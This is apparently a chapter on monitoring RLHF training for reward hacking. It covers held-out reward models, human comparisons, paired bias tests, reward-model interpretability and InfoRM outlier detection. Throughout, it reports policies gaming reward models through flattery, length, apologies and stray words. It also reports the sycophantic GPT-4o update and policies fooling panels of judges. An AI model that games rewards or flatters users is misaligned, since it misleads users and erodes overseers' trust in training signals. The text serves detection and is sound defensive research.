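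In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tracked simple statistics of the outputs while training policies on three tasks. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. But news summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong. On the chat task, the share of answers containing lists rose to about half. Only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the comparison data had lists, so counting lists in that data would not have predicted the increase.

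A script can find repeated phrases by counting every short run of words in the current rollouts and in the SFT model's responses to the same prompts, then sorting them by how much their counts have increased. Lambert lists phrases that became familiar in early chat models, including "As an AI language model" and "Certainly!", along with constant hedging and apology. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologized persistently until the training run collapsed.

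Counting words will not find false claims in ordinary prose, or flattery that takes a different form each time. The most common cause of false alarms is a change in the prompts. A batch with more requests for complaint letters will contain more apologies, so the team should use the same prompts at every checkpoint. An increase in length can also be a false alarm if the longer answers are better, and reading a sample is the quickest way to find out.

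Some teams also run standard benchmarks during training. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* describes stopping training when scores began to fall on any of several tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. These tests can detect lost abilities but not worse advice, and the more tests a team runs, the more likely it is that at least one score will fall by chance. If each of ten independent benchmarks has a 5 per cent chance of a misleading fall, the chance of at least one is about 40 per cent.

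### A held-out reward model

A held-out reward model scores the policy's responses but isn't used to train the policy. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They optimized policies against the first model and used the second only for scoring. They did this with policies and held-out models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

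The two scores agreed closely early in training and then separated. In the run the team highlights, this happened after about 150,000 training samples, when the reward model used for training began to score the policy higher than the held-out model did. Larger reward models were more robust. The timing depends on the set-up. The KL penalty had a β of only 0.001, so even 100 nats of KL lowered a policy's reward by just 0.1 points. The team also capped responses at 32 tokens, which left little room to exploit a preference for longer responses.

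Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable, because each model has its own arbitrary zero. Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples. This aligns the zeros but not the scales, and the larger held-out models gave good and bad policies scores that were further apart. Eisenstein and colleagues instead measured how often a reward model scored the policy's response above the SFT model's. This rate doesn't depend on the zero or the scale, but it becomes uninformative as it nears 100 per cent.

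The gap between the two curves can grow even while quality is improving. If half of any gain in proxy score is noise, as in the calculation by Wen and colleagues, even a perfect held-out score would rise only half as fast as the proxy score from the first step. It is more worrying if the held-out score levels off or falls.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the same idea with AI judges. Every 20 steps, it grades the policy's responses to unfamiliar prompts with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family. It also records the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects, so the team knows where to look.

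The paper looks for divergence over time and argues that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor remove it. This is true if the judge marks every response down by the same amount, but not if it has a fixed bias against lists. If the policy starts to use more lists and people find them helpful, that judge's score will fall behind even though the answers have improved.

### When the held-out model shares the error

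Bai and colleagues caution that their two reward models may make the same errors. If both overrate answers that open by praising the question, both scores will rise as the policy produces more praise, and comparing the scores won't reveal the error.

If a held-out reward model shares some of the proxy's errors, comparing their scores shows only part of how much the proxy overstates an improvement. Suppose half the variation in the proxy score comes from true quality, a quarter from errors that both models make, and a quarter from errors that only the proxy makes, all independent and normally distributed. When optimization raises the proxy score by 1 point, quality rises by 0.5. The held-out score rises by 0.75 because it also includes the shared errors. The gap between the two models is 0.25, but the proxy overstates the improvement by 0.5.

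Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models have in common when they start from the same pretrained language model. They pretrained five small models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. For a given task and size, the resulting 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. They then used one reward model at a time to pick the best of several responses and had the others score its choices. Models from the same pretraining run rated those choices higher than models from other runs did, and the difference persisted in the larger models.

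Both models in Anthropic's test were pretrained on the same data, so Eisenstein and colleagues think the test may have understated reward hacking. Their own evaluation had a similar weakness because one of its two judges was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. The other judge was PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point.

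The held-out reward model should start from a different base model as well as use different training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across all ten, the Llama models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher.

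These inherited biases can also cause a false alarm. A policy trained against a Llama reward model may drift toward that model's biases and score lower on a Gemma reward model, even if its responses haven't become worse. Measuring how much the two reward models disagree on the SFT model's responses gives a baseline.

Even models from different families can share errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average verdict of four evaluators, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and the policy still found strategies that fooled them as a group. Adding evaluators averages out their separate mistakes, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that it does not remove a bias they all share.

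An AI judge can be a poor check on flattery in particular. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering version of an answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate. Three commercial language models from 2024 and 2025, used as judges, chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. A team using one of them as its held-out judge could have recorded an improvement as its policy grew more sycophantic.

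Requiring agreement makes a panel of judges stricter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. If each judge independently recognized 95 per cent of the criteria that a response really met, the panel would credit only 86 per cent, so some gap between the training judge and the panel would exist before training began. The panel also cannot detect omissions in the rubric, because it uses the same rubric as the training judge.

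*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar precaution for a production model. Meta's developers chose among versions using their latest reward models, and added a more general reward model trained on public datasets in case their own models' scores drifted from human preferences. Such a check becomes less reliable the more a team uses it. Wang and colleagues warn that a measure used to decide when to stop training comes under optimization pressure too. Choosing among twenty checkpoints applies far less pressure than thousands of weight updates, but the winner's held-out score will still be somewhat inflated, so a final evaluation should use a different measure.

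### Fresh human judgments

People can compare responses from the current policy with responses from the SFT model, using prompts from neither training set. This comparison comes closest to a gold score and can reveal an error that every reward model shares.

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers converse with two snapshots of a policy and choose between their replies at every turn, then converted the choices to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of 174 Elo points corresponds to one point of reward-model score. The reward model had predicted considerably more improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed.

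Much of the difference arose because the two measurements used different conversations. During training, the reward model scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers talked with the new policies from beginning to end. When the team used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions came much closer to the human results. Any comparison between a score and a human win rate should therefore use the same prompts and responses for both.

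Small samples cause false alarms too. With 400 comparisons, a win rate of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 5 points. A change in the raters or their instructions can move the result by more than that.

Raters making fresh judgments can still favor flattery and confident mistakes, as raters did in the original comparisons. Adding more raters of the same kind would only measure the same preference more precisely.

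### Reading a training log

In the invented log below, the held-out reward model comes from a different model family, and all the checks use the same prompts. Both scores start at zero and are measured in units of the spread of the SFT model's scores. At each checkpoint after the first, people make 400 comparisons between the policy's outputs and the SFT model's.

| Step | Proxy score | KL (nats) | Average words | Opens with praise | Held-out score | Human win rate |
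|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 180 | 2% | 0.0 | – |
| 100 | 0.6 | 4 | 190 | 3% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 200 | 0.9 | 9 | 205 | 4% | 0.7 | 64% |
| 300 | 1.2 | 16 | 225 | 9% | **0.8** | **66%** |
| 400 | 1.6 | 24 | 260 | 22% | 0.8 | 63% |
| 500 | 2.1 | 33 | 310 | 41% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 600 | 2.6 | 42 | 350 | 58% | 0.3 | 46% |

People increasingly prefer the policy's answers up to step 300, so the policy is improving. The gap between the proxy and held-out scores widens from 0.1 to 0.4 over those steps, but ordinary noise in the reward model could cause that.

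The first warnings come at step 400. The held-out score has stopped rising, and more than twice as many responses open by praising the user's question. The human win rate is 3 points lower, but with 400 comparisons that change is too small to mean much, so a team that looked only at the win rate would have no reason to act yet.

By step 500 the evidence is strong. The held-out score has dropped, and the human win rate is 11 points below its peak. The proxy score has also risen above its early trend of 0.3 times √KL, which held until step 300 and predicts 1.7 at step 500 and 1.9 at step 600. The recorded scores are 2.1 and 2.6. Longer responses explain only part of the rise in KL, since length grew by 56 per cent between steps 300 and 600 while KL grew by more than 160 per cent.

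The team should pause the run and compare checkpoints directly, which takes fewer judgments than comparing each with the SFT model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rates imply that people would prefer step 300 to step 500 about 61 per cent of the time, and 400 comparisons would show this clearly. They would prefer step 300 to step 400 only about 53 per cent of the time, which would take around 900 comparisons to confirm. Choosing between steps 200 and 300 is harder still, and the team might reasonably keep step 200 because its outputs contain less of the praise.

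If the human win rate fell while the held-out score kept rising, the held-out reward model would probably share a flaw with the one used in training. If the held-out score fell while the human win rate rose, the held-out model could be misjudging unfamiliar responses, or the raters could be enjoying the praise.

### The paired test

The log shows that praise and the proxy score rose together, but other things changed at the same time. A paired test isolates one feature. The developer takes a response without praise, adds a sentence of praise, leaves the rest alone and has the reward model score both versions. Repeating this across *N* prompts gives an average effect:

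$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,r(x_i,\,y_i^{\text{with}}) - r(x_i,\,y_i^{\text{without}})\,\big]$$

Both versions answer the same prompt, so any offset that training gave to that prompt cancels out in the difference between their scores. A few extreme pairs can distort the average difference, so the share of pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher is also useful.

Suppose that in the test, praise adds 1.5 points to a response's score. Between steps 300 and 600, the share of responses with praise rose by 49 percentage points, which would add about 0.7 to the average proxy score. This is about half of the actual rise of 1.4, so the team should look for another cause, perhaps length.

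*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether a reward model scored responses higher when they contained the word "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts outside the reward model's training data, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two similar responses, one with the word and one without. The responses with the word scored 5.84 on average, against 5.23 for the others, and scored higher in 76.9 per cent of the pairs. Responses written separately may differ in other ways, but it is unlikely that the ones mentioning AI were simply better, because four outside reward models scored the same kind of pairs and more often gave the higher score to the version without the word.

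The test can wrongly indicate a bias if the edit also changes something else. Added jargon usually makes an answer longer, and a rewritten answer takes on the style of the model that rewrote it, which can affect the score because Fein and colleagues found that some reward models favor the styles of particular language models. Having the same model write both versions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, reduces the problem. People may also want the feature, as they did with lists in that study, so a developer needs human votes on some of the pairs before calling the reward model's preference a bias.

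A paired test covers only the features that someone thinks to test. Reading the comparisons where the reward model disagrees most strongly with people can suggest more. *Secrets of RLHF* did this and found that its Chinese reward model gave higher scores to much longer answers, which often contained invented facts, and that its English one gave lower scores to honest admissions of not knowing something. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search. It generated possible explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, then filtered them with counterfactual tests. This left six suspected biases, including ones toward needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

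To test an automated search, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) creates such cases by planting biases in a judge and training policies against it, then runs a detector on the rollouts to look for the resulting behavior.

Developers can run paired tests on a frozen reward model before training starts. Repeating them on later rollouts is useful because the policy may have developed habits that nobody anticipated.

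### The goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of this kind. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but neither rise seemed alarming at the time.

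The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference but not why the word was spreading.

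OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited. This is a share of datasets, whereas the 76.9 per cent in *Alignment Tampering* is a share of pairs. A dataset where the signal slightly favoured creature outputs counts as much as one where it overwhelmingly favoured them, so the figure measures how widespread the tendency was but not how strong.

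The comparison resembles a paired test but is less controlled, because the policy wrote the outputs freely. An answer with a goblin in it may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "a little goblin" with "a little glitch" in otherwise identical answers would show whether the creature itself raised the score, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. Its conclusion that it had unknowingly given high rewards to creature metaphors is still plausible, because the evidence from the reward, the personality and the growth of the habit all supports it.

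The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where it had been rewarded. As mentions increased during training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI suggests that later training reinforced the words by reusing model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a wider search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Word counts can produce false alarms, though, and most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

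OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the words became more common again in its outputs even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction for Codex to suppress them.

No failing evaluation or unusual training curve had revealed the problem, and KL would have been almost useless for detecting it. If one response in a thousand mentioned a goblin and that rate rose by 175 per cent, the change alone could add as little as 0.001 nats to the KL.

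OpenAI calls the source a "reward signal" and doesn't describe its architecture, so we can't tell whether it was a reward model trained on comparisons, a language model judging against written instructions or something else. The case still shows that a reward for one quality can favor an unrelated word.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

OpenAI's checks on an April 2025 update to GPT-4o were fairly thorough, but they missed that the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released the update in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28 because of this behavior. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, gave more detail on May 2.

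The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

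Adding a signal can reverse which of two answers gets the higher combined reward, even if the existing signals work as well as before. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, while the user signal scores the flattering one 0.9 points higher. If the user signal has 30 per cent of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, the honest answer scores 0.15 higher overall. At 50 per cent, the flattering one scores higher by the same amount. OpenAI did not publish its weights, but the example shows why a team should run paired tests on the combined reward as well as on each part.

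Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch evaluation that measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the favorable results. It launched the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

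The A/B tests were not an independent check on the new reward, because the measures OpenAI lists for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to training. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, flattery raises both the training score and the test result, just as it would raise the scores from two reward models that shared a bias toward it.

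OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and let concerns about behavior block a release even when A/B tests looked good. A useful sycophancy evaluation can't depend on whether users enjoy the answer. The test by Fein and colleagues meets that requirement because it adds a user's wrong suggestion to a question with a known answer.

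## Looking inside the reward model during training

A paired test only covers a feature that someone already suspects. A developer who has the reward model's weights can also examine how it computes a score. The last step is simple, because the scalar head produces the score as a weighted sum of the entries in the final hidden vector. The reward model's weights stay fixed while the policy trains, so any difference in its internal activity between rollouts from step 100 and step 500 comes from the rollouts.

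### Splitting the score into contributions

A language model builds its hidden vector by addition. It starts with a vector for the current token, the embedding, and each layer adds two more. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Because the head is a weighted sum, the score splits in the same way:

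$$r = w\cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\big(w\cdot a_\ell + w\cdot m_\ell\big) + b$$

Here $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the vectors that layer ℓ's attention and MLP add at the end of the response. A model with 32 layers has 65 contributions plus the constant *b*. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds a library of inspection tools around this formula.

For example, an invented reward model has one layer, hidden vectors of two numbers, head weights of 2 and −1, and *b* = 0. It scores the same answer twice, once with an opening sentence of praise and once without.

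| Component | Vector with praise | Contribution | Vector without praise | Contribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.0 | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attention | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.5 | (0.5, 0.0) | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| MLP | (0.5, −1.0) | 2.0 | (0.5, 0.0) | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Total | (2.0, 0.5) | 3.5 | (1.5, 1.0) | 2.0 | +1.5 |

Praise adds 1.5 points, a third through attention and the rest through the MLP. The embedding adds nothing because both versions end with the same end-of-text marker.

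Real models rescale the summed vector to a standard size before the head uses it, so the split is exact only if the scaling factor is held fixed. In the example, a further component that added (1, 2) would contribute 2 − 2 = 0. But it would also make the praised answer's vector almost twice as long, so the score after rescaling would fall by nearly half. Nadaf treats the rescaling as part of the head and considers the resulting inconsistency small.

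### Contributions and causes in two open reward models

Nadaf applied the library to two open 8-billion-parameter reward models. One is a Skywork model with an ordinary scalar head. The other, ArmoRM, scores a response on 19 objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. ArmoRM therefore has no single weight vector, so the library uses the average of the 19 objectives' weight vectors as an approximation. Each model scored about 695 pairs from RewardBench, 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity.

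One tool applies the head's weights to the hidden vector after every layer, to show where the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores appears. In the Skywork model, the gap reached half its final size about 90 per cent of the way through the network. In ArmoRM it reached that point earlier, between 64 and 78 per cent of the way through on average, and the position varied much more from pair to pair. Earlier layers may already represent the preference along a different direction from the one the head uses, so a late rise doesn't necessarily mean that the preference forms late.

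Large contributions also came from the end of the network. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each model and category that Nadaf tabulated. In the Skywork model, the MLPs just before it ranked in the top ten nearly as often.

A component's contribution helps explain one score, but it doesn't establish what the score would have been if the component had behaved differently. To test this, Nadaf had the model process a preferred response again, but replaced one component's output with what the same component had produced for the rejected response. A large change in score means that the component matters. Nadaf repeated the swap for all 64 attention and MLP components, then compared their ranking by size of contribution with their ranking by how much the swap changed the score.

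| Category of the pair | Rank correlation, Skywork | Rank correlation, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

These figures would be close to 1 if contributions were a good guide to causal effects. For ArmoRM, the two rankings were unrelated on average, and for the Skywork model, components with large contributions tended to have slightly smaller effects than the others.

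The two measures can differ because a contribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final vector. In the example above, suppose the MLP adds its extra point only when attention has detected praise. Attention's contribution to the gap is 0.5, but swapping its output would remove the whole 1.5. Early layers in a real network also have indirect effects like this, since everything later depends on them. A component can also make a large contribution but have little effect when swapped, because later components compensate for the change. Nadaf attributes the weak effect of the late MLPs to this kind of redundancy.

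That explanation doesn't work for the last MLP. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, it had the largest contribution, 5.60 points, yet swapping the late MLPs had almost no effect. Only the rescaling and the head follow the last MLP, so no later component can compensate for a swap, and the score should change by about as much as the MLP's contribution does. The swapping procedure may be responsible, because the library copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter response. If the rejected response is shorter, the swap never reaches the final token, which is the only one the head scores.

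The large effects are also suspicious. On the same pair, swapping the first layer's MLP output changed the score by 30.3 points, while the average gap between preferred and rejected responses in that category was 6.4. Inserting early activations from one text into the model's processing of another can produce internal states that no real response would, and a score computed from such a state is hard to interpret. The library includes a check for abnormal states, but the comparison used the plain swap without it.

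The test also used only the first pair in each category, which made three pairs per model. Nadaf acknowledges this and treats the separate figures as estimates for particular examples. The result is good evidence that contributions can be misleading, but not of how often they are. A developer can still use contributions to decide where to look. On one high-end GPU, computing them takes about 10 seconds per pair, while a full set of swaps takes about 30 minutes. For a hundred pairs from a checkpoint, contributions would take about 17 minutes and swaps about 50 hours.

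The library's bias probes are paired tests on an even smaller scale, with three pairs for length, two each for confidence, formatting and sycophancy, and one for repetition. Their effect size is the average score difference divided by the spread of the differences, which is nearly meaningless with two pairs. For example, differences of 1.0 and 1.1 points give an effect size of about 15, while differences of 1 and 3 points, which are larger on average, give 1.4. In these probes, the Skywork model appeared to penalize a confident tone and ArmoRM appeared to reward it, but Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per feature before drawing such a conclusion.

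Developers can also compare responses that express a concept, such as agreement or hedging, with responses that don't, to look for a direction in the hidden vector that corresponds to it. Adding one unit of the agreement direction to the Skywork model's activations raised its score by about one point, the largest increase among the six concepts. Yet the bias probes had shown that the same model strongly penalizes flattering agreement with a false claim. The confidence and hedging directions also raised the score, by about 0.77 and 0.71 points, although they are near opposites. The directions probably have something in common besides the concepts they were named after, so a developer who relied on the names could look for the wrong bias.

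### Sparse autoencoders

Even an accurate split by layer is hard to interpret, because each layer does many things at once. The individual numbers in a hidden vector are no easier, because each helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that describes the vector in more recognizable terms, using a long list of features that each have their own direction. An encoder measures how strongly each feature is present and keeps only the strongest few. A decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up those features' directions, weighted by strength. The autoencoder is trained to minimize the difference between the rebuilt vector and the original. Because only a few features can be active at a time, many of them come to correspond to something a person can name, such as computer code or insults.

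If the autoencoder works on the final hidden vector, and feature *i* has strength $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, the score becomes

$$r \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

The product $w\cdot d_i$ is the number of points the feature adds per unit of strength. A developer can calculate it for every feature without running the reward model and then sort the features by it, which could reveal a rewarded feature that nobody had thought to test. The formula is approximate because the rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original. Nadaf's library supports this analysis, but Nadaf had not yet carried it out.

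Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, remove the approximation by making the features part of the reward model. To build their model, SARM, they first train an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, using 50 million passages of ordinary text. They discard the layers above the middle and attach the encoder there, followed by a head with one weight per feature. They then train the remaining layers and the head on 80,000 comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, keeping the encoder frozen. In the version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, at most 192 of about 65,500 features are active for any response, and the score is exactly the sum of each active feature's strength times its weight.

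GPT-4o described each feature based on passages that activated it. A feature described as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and its passages include instructions for deleting evidence of hacking. One described as ethical considerations has a positive weight, and its passages include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email. But another of its passages is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." SARM computes its score from the features active at the last token of a response, so a policy might be able to activate this feature and raise its score by ending every answer with a polite formula. A developer couldn't tell this from the description alone, so it helps to read the passages behind any feature with a large weight.

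To test whether the features have the effects their descriptions suggest, the researchers multiplied the head's weight for one safety feature by a constant. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. This is stronger evidence than a description, but it covers only one feature, which they chose because it was most closely associated with safety.

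SARM's design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Its largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork reward model of nearly twice the size. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features help. Benchmark accuracy only loosely predicts the results of PPO, so it's still unclear whether SARM is harder for a policy to exploit.

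Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, add an autoencoder to a finished reward model instead of building one in. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons concerned with safety, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations three quarters of the way through each network. For each feature, they compared its total strength in the preferred responses, $h^+$, with its total in the rejected ones, $h^-$:

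$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

The constant *C* keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated how relevant the features with the largest differences were to safety, and 32 received the top rating. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80 per cent of the time and never differed by more than two points out of five.

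The top-ranked feature is another example of how limited a description can be. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its *s* value of +0.59 means it was at least 3.9 times as strong in the preferred responses as in the rejected ones. Since the preferred responses in these data are generally the safer ones, the feature may respond to any discussion of a harmful subject, including a careful refusal.

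To test the 32 features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the comparisons that taught safety most strongly, reversed the labels on those comparisons (0.5 per cent of the data, about 500 pairs), and retrained the 1-billion-parameter model. Its score on RewardBench's safety questions fell from 92.3 to 83.1, while its score on ordinary chat hardly changed. Reversing the same number of labels at random harmed neither score. Removing the 4 per cent of pairs that the features marked as least supportive of safety raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. These gains are small, and the smaller model's score varied between 91.2 and 93.0 when pairs were removed at random. But the drop after reversing the selected labels is far too large to be chance, so the features do identify comparisons that the reward model's safety judgements depend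 on.

SAFER's features come from data about safety, and SARM's come from text written before the policy started training, so either autoencoder may lack a feature for a new kind of response that the policy starts producing. A developer can still track the average strength of each existing feature over the run and read the rollouts that activate the fastest-growing ones.

### InfoRM and the share of unusual rollouts

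InfoRM measures whether a rollout is unusual for the reward model but does not try to explain why. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, October 2025) added a statistical test and a new penalty.

The first step happens when the reward model is trained. An ordinary reward model goes straight from a hidden vector of several thousand numbers to the score. InfoRM first compresses that vector into a list of 128 or 256 numbers, the latent vector, and a small network computes the score from it. For each latent number, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and training draws a random value from that range. The loss has two parts:

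$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big) + \beta\,\big(\text{KL}_w + \text{KL}_l\big)$$

The KL terms measure how far each response's latent numbers are from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, and β here sets the strength of the compression. A latent number that stays at the standard values says nothing about the response and costs nothing. One with a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5 carries real information and costs

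$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log\sigma^2\big) = 2.3 \text{ nats}$$

At β = 0.1, the setting that worked best, this adds 0.23 to the loss for that response. Raising a correct prediction from 73 to 88 per cent confidence reduces the loss by less than 0.2, so information that improves the prediction for a pair by only that much adds more to the loss on that pair than it removes. The compression is meant to remove details that fit the training comparisons but have little to do with preference.

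There is some evidence that InfoRM works. The first experiments used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label the data, as Gao and colleagues had done with a different gold model. With 1.4-billion-parameter proxies, the gold score fell late in training under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under InfoRM, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. On real comparisons, the Llama 2 version of InfoRM was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model on test pairs from the same source (73.7 against 73.6 per cent on helpfulness), but more accurate on the original RewardBench (68.7 against 64.9 per cent). With the three other language models, the gain on RewardBench was about one to two points.

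Next, the developer runs a few thousand responses from the SFT model through InfoRM and computes the average latent vector, **μ**, and the covariance matrix **Σ**, which describes how much the latent numbers vary and how they vary together. These describe what ordinary responses look like. For each later rollout with latent vector **s**, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$D^2 = (\mathbf{s}-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\top}\,\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{s}-\boldsymbol\mu)$$

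This is a distance measured in standard deviations. Suppose there are only two latent numbers, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A rollout that differs from the average by 2 on both has a squared distance of 1² + 4² = 17. One that differs by 2.8 on the first and 0.4 on the second is just as far from the average in a straight line, but its squared distance is only 1.4² + 0.8² = 2.6, because it differs mainly in the direction where ordinary responses vary a lot.

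The third step turns the distance into a probability. If the SFT responses follow a bell curve in every direction, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends only on how many latent numbers there are. With two latent numbers, only 1 per cent of SFT responses have a squared distance above 9.2, so the test flags the first rollout but not the second. With 128, the average squared distance is 128 and the 1 per cent threshold is about 168.

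Finally, the developer records the share of rollouts above the threshold, which Miao and colleagues call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. In their experiments with an ordinary reward model, it stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

### What a rise from 1 to 18 per cent can mean

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 rollouts at each checkpoint. Early in training, about 10 exceed the threshold by chance, and any count from 4 to 16 would be normal. Late in training, 180 exceed it. If the policy still produces ordinary responses most of the time, about 8 of the 180 exceed the threshold by chance and about 172 are real outliers, so roughly 17 per cent of rollouts are now of a new kind.

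The same 18 per cent could also arise with no distinct group of outliers. With 128 latent numbers, a change in one is diluted by ordinary variation in the other 127. If every rollout shifted by 4 standard deviations on one latent number, the test would flag only about 9 per cent of them, and a shift of just under 5 would raise that to 18 per cent. In that case the policy's behaviour has changed in every rollout, and someone who read only the flagged ones would wrongly conclude that the rest were unaffected. A plot of all the distances distinguishes the two cases, because a separate group forms a second hump while a general drift moves the whole curve.

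The starting figure of 1 per cent also needs checking. Real latent vectors do not follow a bell curve exactly, so Miao and colleagues discard extreme samples to bring them closer to one. If a developer removes the most unusual SFT responses before measuring what is ordinary, the test will flag similarly unusual new SFT responses, and the false alarm rate may be well above 1 per cent. The developer can find the real starting figure by running the test on fresh SFT responses that were not used to estimate the average.

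A high figure can come from unusually good responses as well as unusually poor ones, because the distance doesn't distinguish between them. For example, a policy that has learned to give much clearer answers than the SFT model could move far from the old average, since InfoRM's latent vector is supposed to keep information such as clarity. The developer still has to read the flagged rollouts or have people compare them.

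### The evidence for the outlier test

Miao and colleagues studied policies built on four language models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B), with prompts from fifteen datasets. On all of them, responses that showed reward hacking were much further from the SFT average than other responses from the same policy. The pattern is unusually consistent for this field, though none of the models is large by current standards.

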